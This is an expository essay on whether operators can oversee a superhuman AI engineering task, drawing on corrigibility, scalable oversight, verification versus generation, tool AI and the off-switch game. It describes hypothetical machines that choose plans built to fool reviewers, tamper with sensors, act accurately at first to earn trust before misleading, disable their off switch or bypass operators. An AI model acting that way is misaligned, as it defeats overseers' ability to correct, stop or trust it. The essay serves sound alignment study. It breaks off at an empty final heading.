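# Overseeing a superhuman AI task whose plans people cannot evaluate

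## What kind of task is meant, and what would an operator correct?

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend. One of its older questions is what people should do with the first system that clearly exceeds human ability. Some researchers would give it a single large engineering job and have operators closely supervise and correct it as it works. Operators are people with the authority to instruct, question, pause or stop the system. But if the job is beyond human ability, they may be unable to tell good work from bad, and it is then unclear what they would correct.

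### Jobs that end

The best-known version of the idea is Eliezer Yudkowsky's task-directed AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine that can work in most domains). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in the online alignment encyclopedia Arbital, describes a machine that follows a series of human orders, each of limited scope. Its opposite is a "sovereign", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for a machine that pursues long-term goals on its own.

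A task-directed machine can ask its user questions before and during its work, though Arbital notes that it must first detect that something is ambiguous. Its builders can also limit its power to what the job needs. Explaining "cure cancer" to it, including side effects, may be easier than explaining everything people value. Even with these advantages, the Arbital entry estimates that the problem only drops from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

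A bounded task is a job limited in space, time, knowledge and effort, after which the machine is finished. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* lists the limits on space, time and effort, and Yudkowsky's later design principles for a limited machine add the limit on knowledge. Writing down a goal with these limits is harder than it looks, as the Arbital entry shows with the enchanted broomstick from Disney's *Sorcerer's Apprentice*. Someone tells the broomstick to fill a cauldron by 1 pm. The outcome scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full by then and 0 otherwise. This goal seems bounded in every way, since extra water can't raise the score above 1.

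But the broomstick maximises its *expected* score, which here is the probability it assigns to the cauldron being full. That probability never quite reaches 1, because a camera might be faulty or a memory wrong. If another bucket raises it from 0.9990 to 0.9991, the broomstick will add that bucket, and it will keep adding more until the workshop floods. The entry's fix is to have the broomstick accept any course of action with an expected score of at least 0.95. The broomstick can then stop, but it can still flood the workshop, because flooding also meets that threshold. Bounding the task removes the reason for endless effort but doesn't ensure that the machine does the job in an acceptable way.

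### Why the jobs are so large

The tasks under discussion are much larger than filling a cauldron, which needs no superhuman AI. They are this large because of a claim about strategy and the idea of a pivotal act, a single large action meant to prevent anyone from later building an AI that destroys the world. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term more broadly, as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later, and notes that since late 2021 researchers have used the term for events that secure a win or drastically raise its probability. The entry deliberately keeps the term narrow. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis would not count, because AI development would continue exactly as before. A limited AI that designs or deploys nanotechnology could count, if the technology gave its operators a direct way to prevent hostile superintelligences.

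In an essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky argues that such an act is necessary. Computing hardware is everywhere and knowledge of algorithms spreads, so he roughly estimates that two years after the first actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. A careful developer who builds only a weak, safe system does nothing about the other five. He concludes that somebody has to use a powerful system to do something big enough to change the situation.

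His usual example is "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train and run AI models. He does not advocate this, because nanomachines that hunt down chips across an open and complicated world would be needlessly hard to align. He describes the example as "a mild overestimate" of the power required, and uses it to test whether a proposal for controlling AI would still control a system that could burn all GPUs.

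If people could already carry out the pivotal act, they would not need to wait for the machine. So the machine has to work out things its operators could not, and Yudkowsky goes as far as claiming that there is no pivotal plan people can check. The supervision problem does not depend on whether seeking a single pivotal act is the right strategy. A common complaint is that this search misdescribes a messy problem that many smaller improvements would handle better. Even if that is right, a company that gave a machine a job beyond human engineering for purely commercial reasons would face the same difficulty.

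Suppose operators ask a machine to design and build a molecular-scale factory, which assembles products molecule by molecule. The work has twelve stages. The finished design has 10,000 parts, and no engineer could have designed any of them. The numbers are made up, and nobody has built such a factory or a machine that could design one.

In the discussion below the Arbital entry on task-directed AGI, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that involving a person in every medium- or long-term decision "will rapidly become impractical". He adds that a strictly superhuman machine wouldn't need that involvement anyway, because it could predict what the person would say and consult a real one only occasionally. Yudkowsky answers that, for early machines at least, people are there to supply direction, since a machine may be superhumanly good at well-specified problems and still use that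 skill toward ends people would not choose. This seems right about the role people play, and it means an operator need not be a better engineer than the machine. But operators can correct the work only if they can tell that it is heading toward a different outcome from the one they want.

### Five things to correct

A corrigible AI system accepts correction by its operators, including shutdown, and does not undermine it. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) introduced the notion for a system that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite default incentives to resist. An agent can have such incentives without malice. If someone alters a stamp-collecting agent to collect bottle caps instead, it will end up with fewer stamps, so the alteration is a bad outcome by its current goal.

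In Arbital's *Corrigibility*, a corrigible agent does not interfere when its operators try to modify, impede or halt it. It also does not deceive or manipulate them, or obscure its thinking. If it builds other agents, it preserves the corrigibility of the whole system. A stronger form would have the agent rebuild a broken shutdown button, but *Corrigibility* leaves this out of the core definition because people might prefer an agent that stays passive about its own shutdown. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, instead calls a goal corrigible if it gives the AI no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown.

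All of these definitions concern how the machine responds to a correction, not whether the correction is good. A perfectly corrigible factory-builder would obey an order to stop even if it came at the worst possible moment. In his post *Corrigibility*, Christiano uses the word more broadly, for a system that also helps people stay informed about its behaviour and fix their mistakes. This is closer to what an operator of the factory project needs, but it requires much more of the machine than obeying an off-switch.

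"Correcting the machine" can also mean several different acts, which make different demands on the operator. Here, "the plan" means the sequence of actions the machine intends to take, including any it has not yet shown anyone. An "artifact" is anything the machine makes while carrying out the plan, such as a design, a program or a device.

| Object of correction | In the factory example | What the operator has to judge |
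|---|---|---|
| Goal | Change the order: the factory should make one medicine and nothing else | Which outcomes people want |
| Plan | Reject the twelve-stage sequence and ask for another | Where the whole sequence leads |
| Single step | Refuse the purchase of a chemical | What the step does, and often what later steps do with it |
| Artifact | Scrap a part or send it back for redesign | How the part behaves, alone and in the assembled factory |
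| Machine | Pause it, shut it down or retrain it | Whether something is wrong with it |

An operator needs no engineering knowledge to correct the goal. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Task identification problem*, treats this mainly as a matter of communication, in which the machine has to learn what the next task is and which outcomes count as fulfilling it. An operator who realises that she asked for the wrong product can say so without understanding its parts. But people often discover that they stated a goal badly by seeing what the machine proposes to do, and then they still have to read the plan.

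An operator can't correct a plan without judging it. In *Safe plan identification and verification* (2016), Yudkowsky asks that the machine identify the outcomes that fulfil the task and find an acceptable plan for reaching one of them, and that the user be able to verify through further questions that the plan is acceptable. The last requirement is the hard one for the factory.

Operators can partly evaluate individual steps and artifacts. Some steps are obviously wrong, such as trying to access a computer the machine has no permission to use. Operators can also bench-test a part without knowing why it works. Neither check catches harm that comes from a combination of steps or parts. A chemical that is harmless in stage four may be dangerous because of its planned use in stage nine, and the operator who approves the purchase can't tell this from the purchase alone.

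Shutting the machine down is the easiest correction to carry out. Operators can also have good reasons for it that have nothing to do with the plan's merits, such as the machine overspending its budget, contacting someone it was not supposed to contact, or lying about a fact they could check. Without such a sign, they need some other reason to shut it down at stage seven rather than at stage three or never, and the natural place to look for one is the plan.

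### Too much to read, or impossible to understand

Scalable oversight refers to methods, mostly using AI assistance, for supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most skills relevant to the task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) had used the term for the more modest problem of making limited human attention go further, such as when nobody has time to inspect every room a cleaning robot has tidied.

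The two usages correspond to two ways an operator's judgement fails. Either the machine produces more than people can read, or no expert understands the output, however long they read. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists speed, scale and domain expertise as ways a system may exceed people. Speed and scale lead to the first problem, and superior expertise leads to the second.

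A little arithmetic on the factory shows why the difference matters. Say that 1 percent of the 10,000 parts carry a dangerous flaw. Engineers inspect *n* parts at random, and when a flawed part is in front of them they recognise the flaw with probability *d*. The chance that they find at least one flaw is roughly

1 − (1 − 0.01*d*)^*n*.

With perfect recognition (*d* = 1), 300 inspections find a flaw about 95 percent of the time, so the engineers can leave most of the design unread and still probably learn that something is wrong. If they recognise only one flaw in a hundred (*d* = 0.01), the same 300 inspections succeed about 3 percent of the time, and inspecting every part raises this only to about 63 percent. At *d* = 0, no number of inspections helps. Hiring more engineers raises *n* but not *d*, which depends on what engineers know. The formula also assumes many flaws, each confined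 to a single part, which makes detection easier. If only one part in the factory is dangerous, 300 random inspections have a 3 percent chance of even including it.

People already struggle to oversee AI work because there is so much of it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75 percent or more of their new code, and quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They argue that volume may overwhelm human oversight long before AI output passes expert understanding. Their data from leading open-source AI projects show more code and fewer review comments per line. This is decent evidence that reviewers are giving each line less attention, but it doesn't show how long it will be before AI output passes expert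 understanding.

Their remedy also shows the difference between the two failures. They propose that independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of research to explain it without AI help, and that work on it stop if those people cannot. The auditors would not expect anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, or to understand deep learning better than the industry generally does. Such a rule can force people to read what they could have understood, but nobody could pass an audit on the factory's parts if no living engineer can understand them.

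Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of how developers train models on human ratings. They class mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable, and the inability to evaluate difficult work even with perfect information and extended time as fundamental. One of their examples is an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people with unlimited time to check machine-written summaries of passages still missed more than half of the critical errors. Nothing in a summary is beyond human understanding, so *d* can be well below 1 even when a task involves no superhuman engineering.

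An operator of the factory project might be able to understand any part she chose to study, but be unable to study most of them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a similar situation. It supposes that AI assistance lets people determine whether any given action is acceptable, and concludes that for very powerful models, doing this for every action would still take too many resources. The operator might instead have unlimited time and still not understand the parts, so solving one problem does not solve the other. The fact that no engineer could have *designed* the parts does not show which problem she faces, because people can often check a solution they would never have found.

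## Can people check the plan before it is carried out?

Checking a filled-in sudoku takes a minute, however long the solver needed. If plans for superhuman engineering were like sudokus, operators could let the machine find one, read it, and approve or reject it before anything happened. Yudkowsky thinks the plans that matter are not like this. He makes the case in four entries of the essay on MIRI's website, which he first published in 2022 as *AGI Ruin*. Set out as premises, it runs:

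1. The machine searches through options that people do not consider.
2. Its outputs act through a world that people only partly know.
3. A plan that people could not have made relies on at least one fact they lack.
4. Seeing the plan does not supply that fact.

He concludes that people can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan would do. So there is no output that is strong enough for a pivotal act, too dangerous to use unchecked, and safe once people have checked it.

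The fourth premise comes from Yudkowsky's example of an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century could follow every pipe in a correct design for one and still not know why cold air comes out, because the machine depends on how pressure changes a fluid's boiling point, which nobody knew about yet. Yudkowsky uses the example to argue that a machine could manipulate people by means they wouldn't understand even if they saw its strategy, but it applies at least as well to engineering plans.

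### Which facts are missing

The first premise is true of any machine worth using for the job, but it doesn't prove much alone, because an operator only has to judge the plan the machine chose, not the millions it rejected. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Internet security depends on this being practically impossible, but anyone with a computer can check a proposed answer in a split second.

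The third premise supports Yudkowsky's conclusion only for plans that depend on regularities people haven't discovered. He says that the machine knows, at the least, that a certain sequence of actions leads to the outcome people want. People lacked that fact, but they also lacked the fact that these two primes multiply to that number, and they can confirm it by multiplying once a machine gives them the primes. With the air conditioner, the missing fact is about how the world works, and people can't get it from the drawing. A plan can also be beyond human ability because finding it takes more searching than people have time for, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't work for plans of that kind.

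Christiano doubts that early powerful systems will need many plans that people cannot evaluate. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to Yudkowsky's essay, argues that AI systems are fast and cheap enough to transform the world well before they need a superhuman understanding of much of it. He also thinks they may build most of their scientific knowledge through explicit reasoning that human scientists would recognise. If AI can one day build decisive nanotechnology, he expects earlier systems to have already either radically advanced human research or killed people in more ordinary ways. If they have advanced research, the engineers who read the factory's design would know far more than engineers do today.

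But in a footnote to the same post, Christiano acknowledges a serious difficulty. A machine might tamper with its sensors by exploiting facts so unfamiliar to people that they couldn't recognise the tampering even after studying the proposed actions for a very long time. He adds that some bad actions have no consequences people could recognise for many years. So he and Yudkowsky agree that uncheckable plans are possible, but they disagree about how soon such plans will arrive and whether useful AI has to rely on them.

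The second premise, that people only partly know the world, is true of every plan anyone has ever approved. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, because experience had shown what they did. But gaining that experience meant giving people the drugs, and the operators can likewise learn from a trial of the machine's plan only by carrying out part of it. Simulations avoid this problem only if they include the relevant physics. If the thirteenth-century readers had simulated the air conditioner from everything they knew, the simulation would have shown a pump pushing fluid round in a circle while the air stayed warm.

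The conclusion also sets a very high standard, since it concerns *all* of a plan's effects. Yudkowsky himself remarks that you couldn't guarantee you had understood all the effects of a plan by an unaligned human who was as smart as you and trying to fool you. He is right, but people hire architects anyway. They check part of the work and rely on reputation, professional training and the threat of a lawsuit for the rest. A new kind of machine offers few of these other assurances, so people would have to rely more on checking its plan. The stakes are also higher, since a bad building can kill the people inside it and Yudkowsky is worried about a mistake that kills everyone. It seems to me that his premises show that people can't check such a plan completely, but leave open whether they can check it well enough, which depends on the plan and on what happens if they're wrong.

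### Easier to check than to make

Christiano replies more generally that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every domain of research and development, and he calls Yudkowsky's claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* states the same principle and extends it to alignment research.

This experience is good evidence that people gain by delegating work and checking the results, but it doesn't show that they can always finish the checking. If human engineers would need 10,000 years to design the factory, and checking takes 1 percent as long as designing, they would still need a century to check the design. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth guesses that Christiano's underlying intuition is stronger, namely that checking is generally *easy*. If that were true, people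 could delegate nearly anything.

Wentworth thinks even the weaker principle comes from a biased sample. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he starts from NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are hard to solve (the conjecture that P ≠ NP). But NP includes only problems that are easy to check, so it's not surprising that checking is the easier part there.

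His counterexample is writing a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. This is trivial, since a program that prints one word and ends will do. But no checker can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

Several commenters answered that a checker doesn't have to decide hard cases. If you ask for a program that halts and receive one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, you can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts. Another commenter offered what may be a better example for Wentworth. A semiprime is the product of two primes. Anyone can make a large one by multiplying two large primes, but to check that a given number is semiprime, you would have to factor it. Cook uses the same numbers to show that checking is easy when the maker hands over the factors. An operator could refuse any number that comes without its factors,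 and likewise any plan that comes without whatever would make it easy to check.

This rule excludes every plan for which no such support exists, and these may include all the plans strong enough for the job. Many websites accept a smaller limitation of this kind when they let users write in a simple markup language but refuse ordinary HTML, because it is hard to verify that HTML is harmless. The rule also protects the operator only from plans that she knows she doesn't understand, and a harmful plan can look obviously fine to her.

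### A machine that selects for approval

According to one reply to the commenters, this becomes likely when there is an adversary, because someone searching for plans that fool the checker will also find plans that fool her sense of what is obvious. According to the same reply, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and if missing one meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The response was that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

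How large a chance operators need depends on how the machine picks its plans. Suppose reviewers catch 95 percent of harmful plans and approve all harmless ones. If one plan in ten is harmful and the machine isn't selecting for plans that get past them, about 1 in 180 approved plans is harmful. Now suppose the machine's goal favours a harmful plan, it can think of a hundred of them, and it can predict how the reviewers will react. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of the hundred would pass is

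1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994,

and the machine submits that one. The reviewers are no worse than before, but the breadth of the machine's search now works against them.

Sending plans back can have a similar effect even if the machine can't predict how reviewers will respond. If it answers each rejection with a new harmful plan, it has a better than even chance of getting one approved by the fourteenth attempt. Operators can reasonably ask for a new version of an unclear plan, but if they catch a clearly harmful one, they should stop and find out why the machine proposed it.

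The same discussion contains a little evidence on how well people recognise hidden flaws. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers compete to write code that looks innocent but does something malicious. A commenter who looked at some of the results found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. An opponent objected that people would mostly fail to notice any flaws they couldn't recognise. The commenter replied that one can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and can settle disputes about software by running the attack.

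This is decent evidence that a flaw can be hard to find but easy to confirm, which is the main hope behind using other AI systems to look for flaws. However, people wrote those programs, in a language that people designed. Pointing the thirteenth-century readers to the right pipe in the air conditioner would not have helped them confirm a flaw in the same way.

### Reaching the goal and doing nothing else

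Most examples of easy checking concern whether something works. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, notes that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers many years to write, while people can quickly verify that it works properly. But clicking through the site won't reveal whether it leaks passwords. An acceptable plan, in Yudkowsky's account, also has to reach its outcome "without bad side effects". For a plan *p* and a goal *G*, the operator therefore has to check two statements:

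- *p* leads to *G*.
- For every harm *h*, *p* does not lead to *h*.

A single demonstration can provide strong evidence for the first statement. The second covers every possible harm, including harms nobody has thought of. One commenter on Wentworth's post compares it to problems in co-NP, where a "no" answer has a proof that is quick to check. For example, if the question is whether a plan is free of any hidden world-ending message, someone can prove the answer is "no" by pointing to the message, but there is nothing to point to if the answer is "yes". The commenter suspects that recognising the first half of a strategy for taking over the world is harder still. It resembles working out who will win a board game, where you have to consider every reply to every move. These comparisons are loose because complexity classes apply to precisely defined problems, and "harm" isn't precisely defined.

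The history of refrigeration shows that people can confirm a plan will work without finding all the harm it will do. The engineers who began using chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 knew exactly why their machines produced cold air. They had also checked for the harms they knew about, and they liked these gases because, unlike several earlier refrigerants, they were neither very poisonous nor flammable. Nobody had tried to fool the engineers, yet it was not until 1974 that chemists worked out that the gases could destroy the ozone layer.

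With the molecular factory, operators could feed in raw materials, collect the medicine and test it. To show that the factory never makes anything else, they would have to consider every input, setting and year of operation. Christiano's appeal to ordinary research is much more convincing for the first check than for the second. When people fail the second check, they can often find the damage later and repair it, as governments did when they agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, but an operator who wants to approve a plan in advance is trying not to depend on later repair.

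### A tool that only displays plans

The hope that people could stay safe by reading an AI's plans before they are carried out goes back at least to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In May 2012 he published a critique of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. One of his objections, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute was neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he does. It shows the driver a route and leaves the driving to her. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern traces the proposal to Karnofsky's 2011 discussions with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

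*Tools versus agents* quotes Karnofsky's definitions of tool and agent AIs. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely intermediate outcomes and other high-scoring actions. A tool asked to prevent human suffering might display one plan that kills all humans and another that cures all diseases, and the user could then choose the second.

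The user is safe in this example because the first plan is labelled "kill all humans". A sequence of 10,000 manufacturing steps could have the same result without containing those words. To warn the user in its summary, the tool would have to work out which of the plan's countless effects the user cares about, and this is much of what makes an agent hard to build safely. According to the wiki entry *Tool AI*, Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky by listing several ways in which tools are similarly hard to specify and make safe, and he pointed out that leading AGI thinkers did not commonly propose tool AI. Google Maps avoids most of this problem because drivers already understand roads, and a bad route usually delays them by only a few minutes.

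Tools may also soon become agents. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, predicts that someone will ask a tool for the best action as commands to a robot. A trivial loop then turns the tool into an agent. Careful operators could refuse to add the loop, but they would still have to judge the plan.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, returned to the idea in written conversations with Yudkowsky in 2021. He suggested a system that writes plans for people to look at but doesn't carry them out. Yudkowsky asked why this would be safer. If a superintelligence designs nanomachines, he saw no obvious difference between the system sending the DNA sequences to a laboratory itself and people reading them and retyping them into an email. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, summarized this argument, and he and Yudkowsky discussed the summary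 in a later conversation in the series. In Shah's summary, the plan itself is risky. If the machine made it for a goal that people didn't intend, and they don't understand it, the plan can cause extinction no matter who carries it out.

Ngo suggested narrower versions, in which the system could plan only for hypothetical situations or give only a short, high-level description of a plan. Yudkowsky granted that a planner for hypothetical situations could be noticeably less dangerous, but objected that anyone could feed it the real situation. He also asked why a short plan would be hard to find, and why people hadn't already made such a plan if they could follow it.

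Some ideas are hard to find but easy to follow, though. In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors in a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths fell sharply, before germ theory could explain why. Any doctor could have carried out this plan and judged that it was unlikely to do much harm. So people can sometimes check a plan without knowing why it works, especially if it consists of a few familiar steps. A factory with 10,000 unfamiliar parts doesn't fit that description, and nobody has shown that a plan that does could achieve what Yudkowsky wants from a pivotal act.

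Yudkowsky told Ngo that if a machine-checkable proof of some theorem were enough to save the world, he would immediately work on building an AI to find it. But he knows of no pivotal act that consists only of a proof.

Shah thinks displaying plans helps more than Yudkowsky allows. Shah argues that a displayed plan can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for the people carrying it out to realise where it leads. This raises the level of intelligence at which the machine becomes dangerous, and Shah thinks it reasonably likely that this would be enough for a pivotal act. Yudkowsky pictures megabytes of instructions that no human could check, telling small manipulators how to lay trillions of atoms.

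People seem to add more protection when they understand the steps they carry out. Someone who copies instructions she can't read adds almost none. A team that understands each step might notice that one has no good reason behind it, and could refuse to go on. The factory would need a plan whose steps people can understand, and its 10,000 parts make that unlikely.

### Approving a forecast

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom suggests a way for operators to judge a plan's predicted results without reading the plan. He uses the word "genie" for a machine that carries out a command and then waits for the next one. Before acting, a genie could show its user a prediction of the command's most important results and ask for confirmation. If it predicted that the factory project would produce a plant of a certain size, on a certain site, that makes a million doses a year and releases only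 water vapour, the operator could decide whether she wanted this without knowing any engineering.

But she would be approving a forecast, and it could be wrong in ways she can't see. The genie would probably use the same model of the world to make the plan and the forecast. If that model omits the effect of a gas on the ozone layer, the plan may use the gas and the forecast will show an intact ozone layer. The forecast also has to leave out nearly everything that will happen, so the genie needs to know which results matter to her, as Karnofsky's tool does. And if the forecast covers only what cameras and instruments will show, it can be accurate even if the genie tampers with them.

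A good record would give her some reason to trust the genie. Suppose it has made 300 forecasts about small jobs and all came true. By the same arithmetic as for the 300 inspected parts, she can be fairly confident that its error rate on small jobs is below 1 percent. But the factory is a larger job, and the forecast for it may depend on parts of the genie's model that the earlier forecasts never tested. A genie that would mislead her about the factory would also have good reason to be accurate about everything before it, to earn her approval.

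## Why would a machine defer to operators who cannot judge its plan?

Operators who can't check a plan in advance may still be able to stop it, but only if the machine lets them. A machine defers when it lets the operator's decision stand even if it estimates that a different one would be better. A machine pursuing a goal needs a reason to defer, because it will rarely reach the goal once it is switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. One possible reason to defer is that the operator knows something the machine doesn't.

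### A machine that gains by asking

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this reason into a small mathematical model. A robot is considering one action, which is worth *U* to a person. The robot's aim is to make things go as well as possible for her, but it isn't sure what *U* is, and she knows. It has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass her, which yields *U*.
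- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can tell her what it intends and wait for her to allow the action or switch it off.

A rational person allows the action if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative, so waiting yields *U* or 0, whichever is larger. The robot has to choose before it learns *U*, so it compares averages, weighted by probability and written E. Waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], and the better of the other two options is worth max(E[*U*], 0). Since max(*U*, 0) is never below *U* and never below 0, its average can't be below either of theirs:

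E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

So the robot never loses by waiting, and it gains whenever it thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. This gives it a reason to wait without a separate rule about obedience.

Suppose the machine building the molecular factory assigns its next step a 0.9 probability of being worth +1 and a 0.1 probability of being worth −5. Acting at once yields 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average. If the machine instead defers to an operator who can always tell good steps from bad ones, she allows the good ones and stops the bad ones, which prevents the expected harm of 0.5 and raises the average to 0.9.

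This works only because her decision carries information. Someone who allowed half of all steps at random would bring the average down to 0.2, and the machine would do better to ignore that person's decisions.

### An operator who makes mistakes

Now suppose the operator judges correctly with probability *p*, whether the step is good or bad. Good steps go ahead with probability *p* and bad ones with probability 1 − *p*, so deferring yields

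0.9*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) = 1.4*p* − 0.5.

This exceeds 0.4 only if *p* is above about 0.64. An operator who is right 60 percent of the time does better than chance, but a machine with these beliefs still has no reason to defer to her.

The more confident the machine is in its plan, the more accurate the operator must be before the machine will defer. If it thinks only one step in a hundred is bad, it will defer only to an operator who is right more than 95 percent of the time. This is reasonable if its confidence is justified. But suppose one step in ten is actually bad and the operator is right 90 percent of the time. The overconfident machine acts without asking and gets 0.4 on average, when deferring would have yielded 0.76. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent that is too sure of its own evaluations will be hard to correct.

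Operators who judge plans poorly are dangerous mainly when the machine's own estimate favours going ahead. If the bad outcome were worth −500 and had a 1% probability, acting without asking would be worth about −4 on average, so a machine that didn't trust its operator would switch itself off.

The kind of mistakes the operator makes also matters. If she rejects every plan she doesn't understand, she stops all the good steps as well as the bad ones, so deferring to her yields 0 and the machine prefers to act. If she approves everything, deferring yields 0.4 and the machine loses nothing by deferring. If she approves everything except one bad step in ten, deferring yields 0.45. A machine of this kind therefore has more reason to defer to a permissive operator than to a cautious one, although most people would want an operator who can't judge the plan to be cautious.

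Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a milder model of mistakes, in which a person allows an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means worse judgement. With β = 1, she allows a step worth +1 about 73 percent of the time and a step worth −5 less than 1 percent of the time, and deferring to her yields about 0.65. The formula assumes that people rarely go wrong when a lot is at stake. That may be true of someone choosing between familiar options, but the engineers who adopted chlorofluorocarbons made a very large mistake even though the stakes were high. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the formula, which it calls typically unrealistic, and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

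Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which a self-driving car's only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool. Nobody would want this car to give the toddler an off switch, because even if something were wrong with its driving, the toddler couldn't work out what. Operators of a project beyond human engineering would be uncomfortably close to the toddler's position.

Designers could try to restore deference by increasing the machine's uncertainty. This works in the model, but the machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and adding more makes it choose worse. The loss grows with the number of options, and a superhuman engineer would have a great many.

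In the model, the machine can learn what people want only from the operator's decision. A machine with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself.

Soares and colleagues had already objected in 2015 that uncertainty about a goal doesn't ensure that a machine will accept correction. They imagine a machine that is meant to maximise people's internal satisfaction but isn't sure what produces it. The programmers expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The machine would have reason to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. It is uncertain only about the facts, so it doesn't question the mistaken rule it applies to them.

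### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant. An operator of the factory project knows what she wants from it, but the machine knows far more about what the parts will do. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when knowledge is divided like this. It assumes that the person and the machine want the same thing and that both reason perfectly.

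In their simplest example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The machine has a piece of code that is either legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0, and only the machine knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

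| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the machine always asks before running anything. On version 1.0, the person faces an even chance of +3 or −5, so she refuses. On version 2.0, she faces an even chance of −1 or +5, so she agrees. The average payoff over the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The person and the machine can do better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, but they now also collect the +3. The average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the best they can do without talking to each other. Part of the gain comes from the person learning that the code is modern whenever the machine asks.

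So a machine can have good reason to bypass a perfectly rational person who shares its aims. Garber and colleagues also prove that the two lose nothing if the machine always defers when the person knows everything relevant that it knows, or if it never defers when it knows everything relevant that the person knows. By this reasoning, an operator who can't judge the factory's design is worth consulting only while she knows something about her own wishes or circumstances that the machine doesn't yet know.

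The machine could remedy this by sharing what it knows. If it can tell the person which kind of code it has, she can choose correctly in all four cases, the average rises to 2, and always deferring is optimal again. But the person in the model immediately draws every correct conclusion from what she hears. The thirteenth-century readers had a complete drawing of the air conditioner, and it didn't help them. For the result to apply to the factory, the machine would have to explain what the design will do in a way the operator can use.

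Partial communication can even make the machine defer less. In another of their examples, the machine makes one of three findings. Say that two of them are rare, with a probability of 1 percent each, and the third is common. If the machine can't tell the person which finding it made, it does best by always deferring. If it gets a signal with two settings, it can do best by using them to tell the two rare findings apart and acting alone on the common one, so that it now defers only 2 percent of the time. With three settings it can report any finding, and it goes back to always deferring. (With the payoffs that Garber and colleagues chose, a policy of always deferring does equally well in the middle case, but raising one payoff slightly breaks the tie.)

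Giving the person more information of her own can also make the machine defer to her less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, she at first sees only whether her version number begins with 1 or 2, and the machine always asks. When she can see the full version number, the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the best policy now has the machine run one type of code without asking.

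In all these games, the machine bypasses the person because that is better for her on average. Garber and colleagues argue that this may still be a problem, because the payoffs may not capture everything she cares about. The machine would then avoid shutdown to maximise incomplete payoffs, and she would lose her chance to point out what is missing.

### What obedience costs

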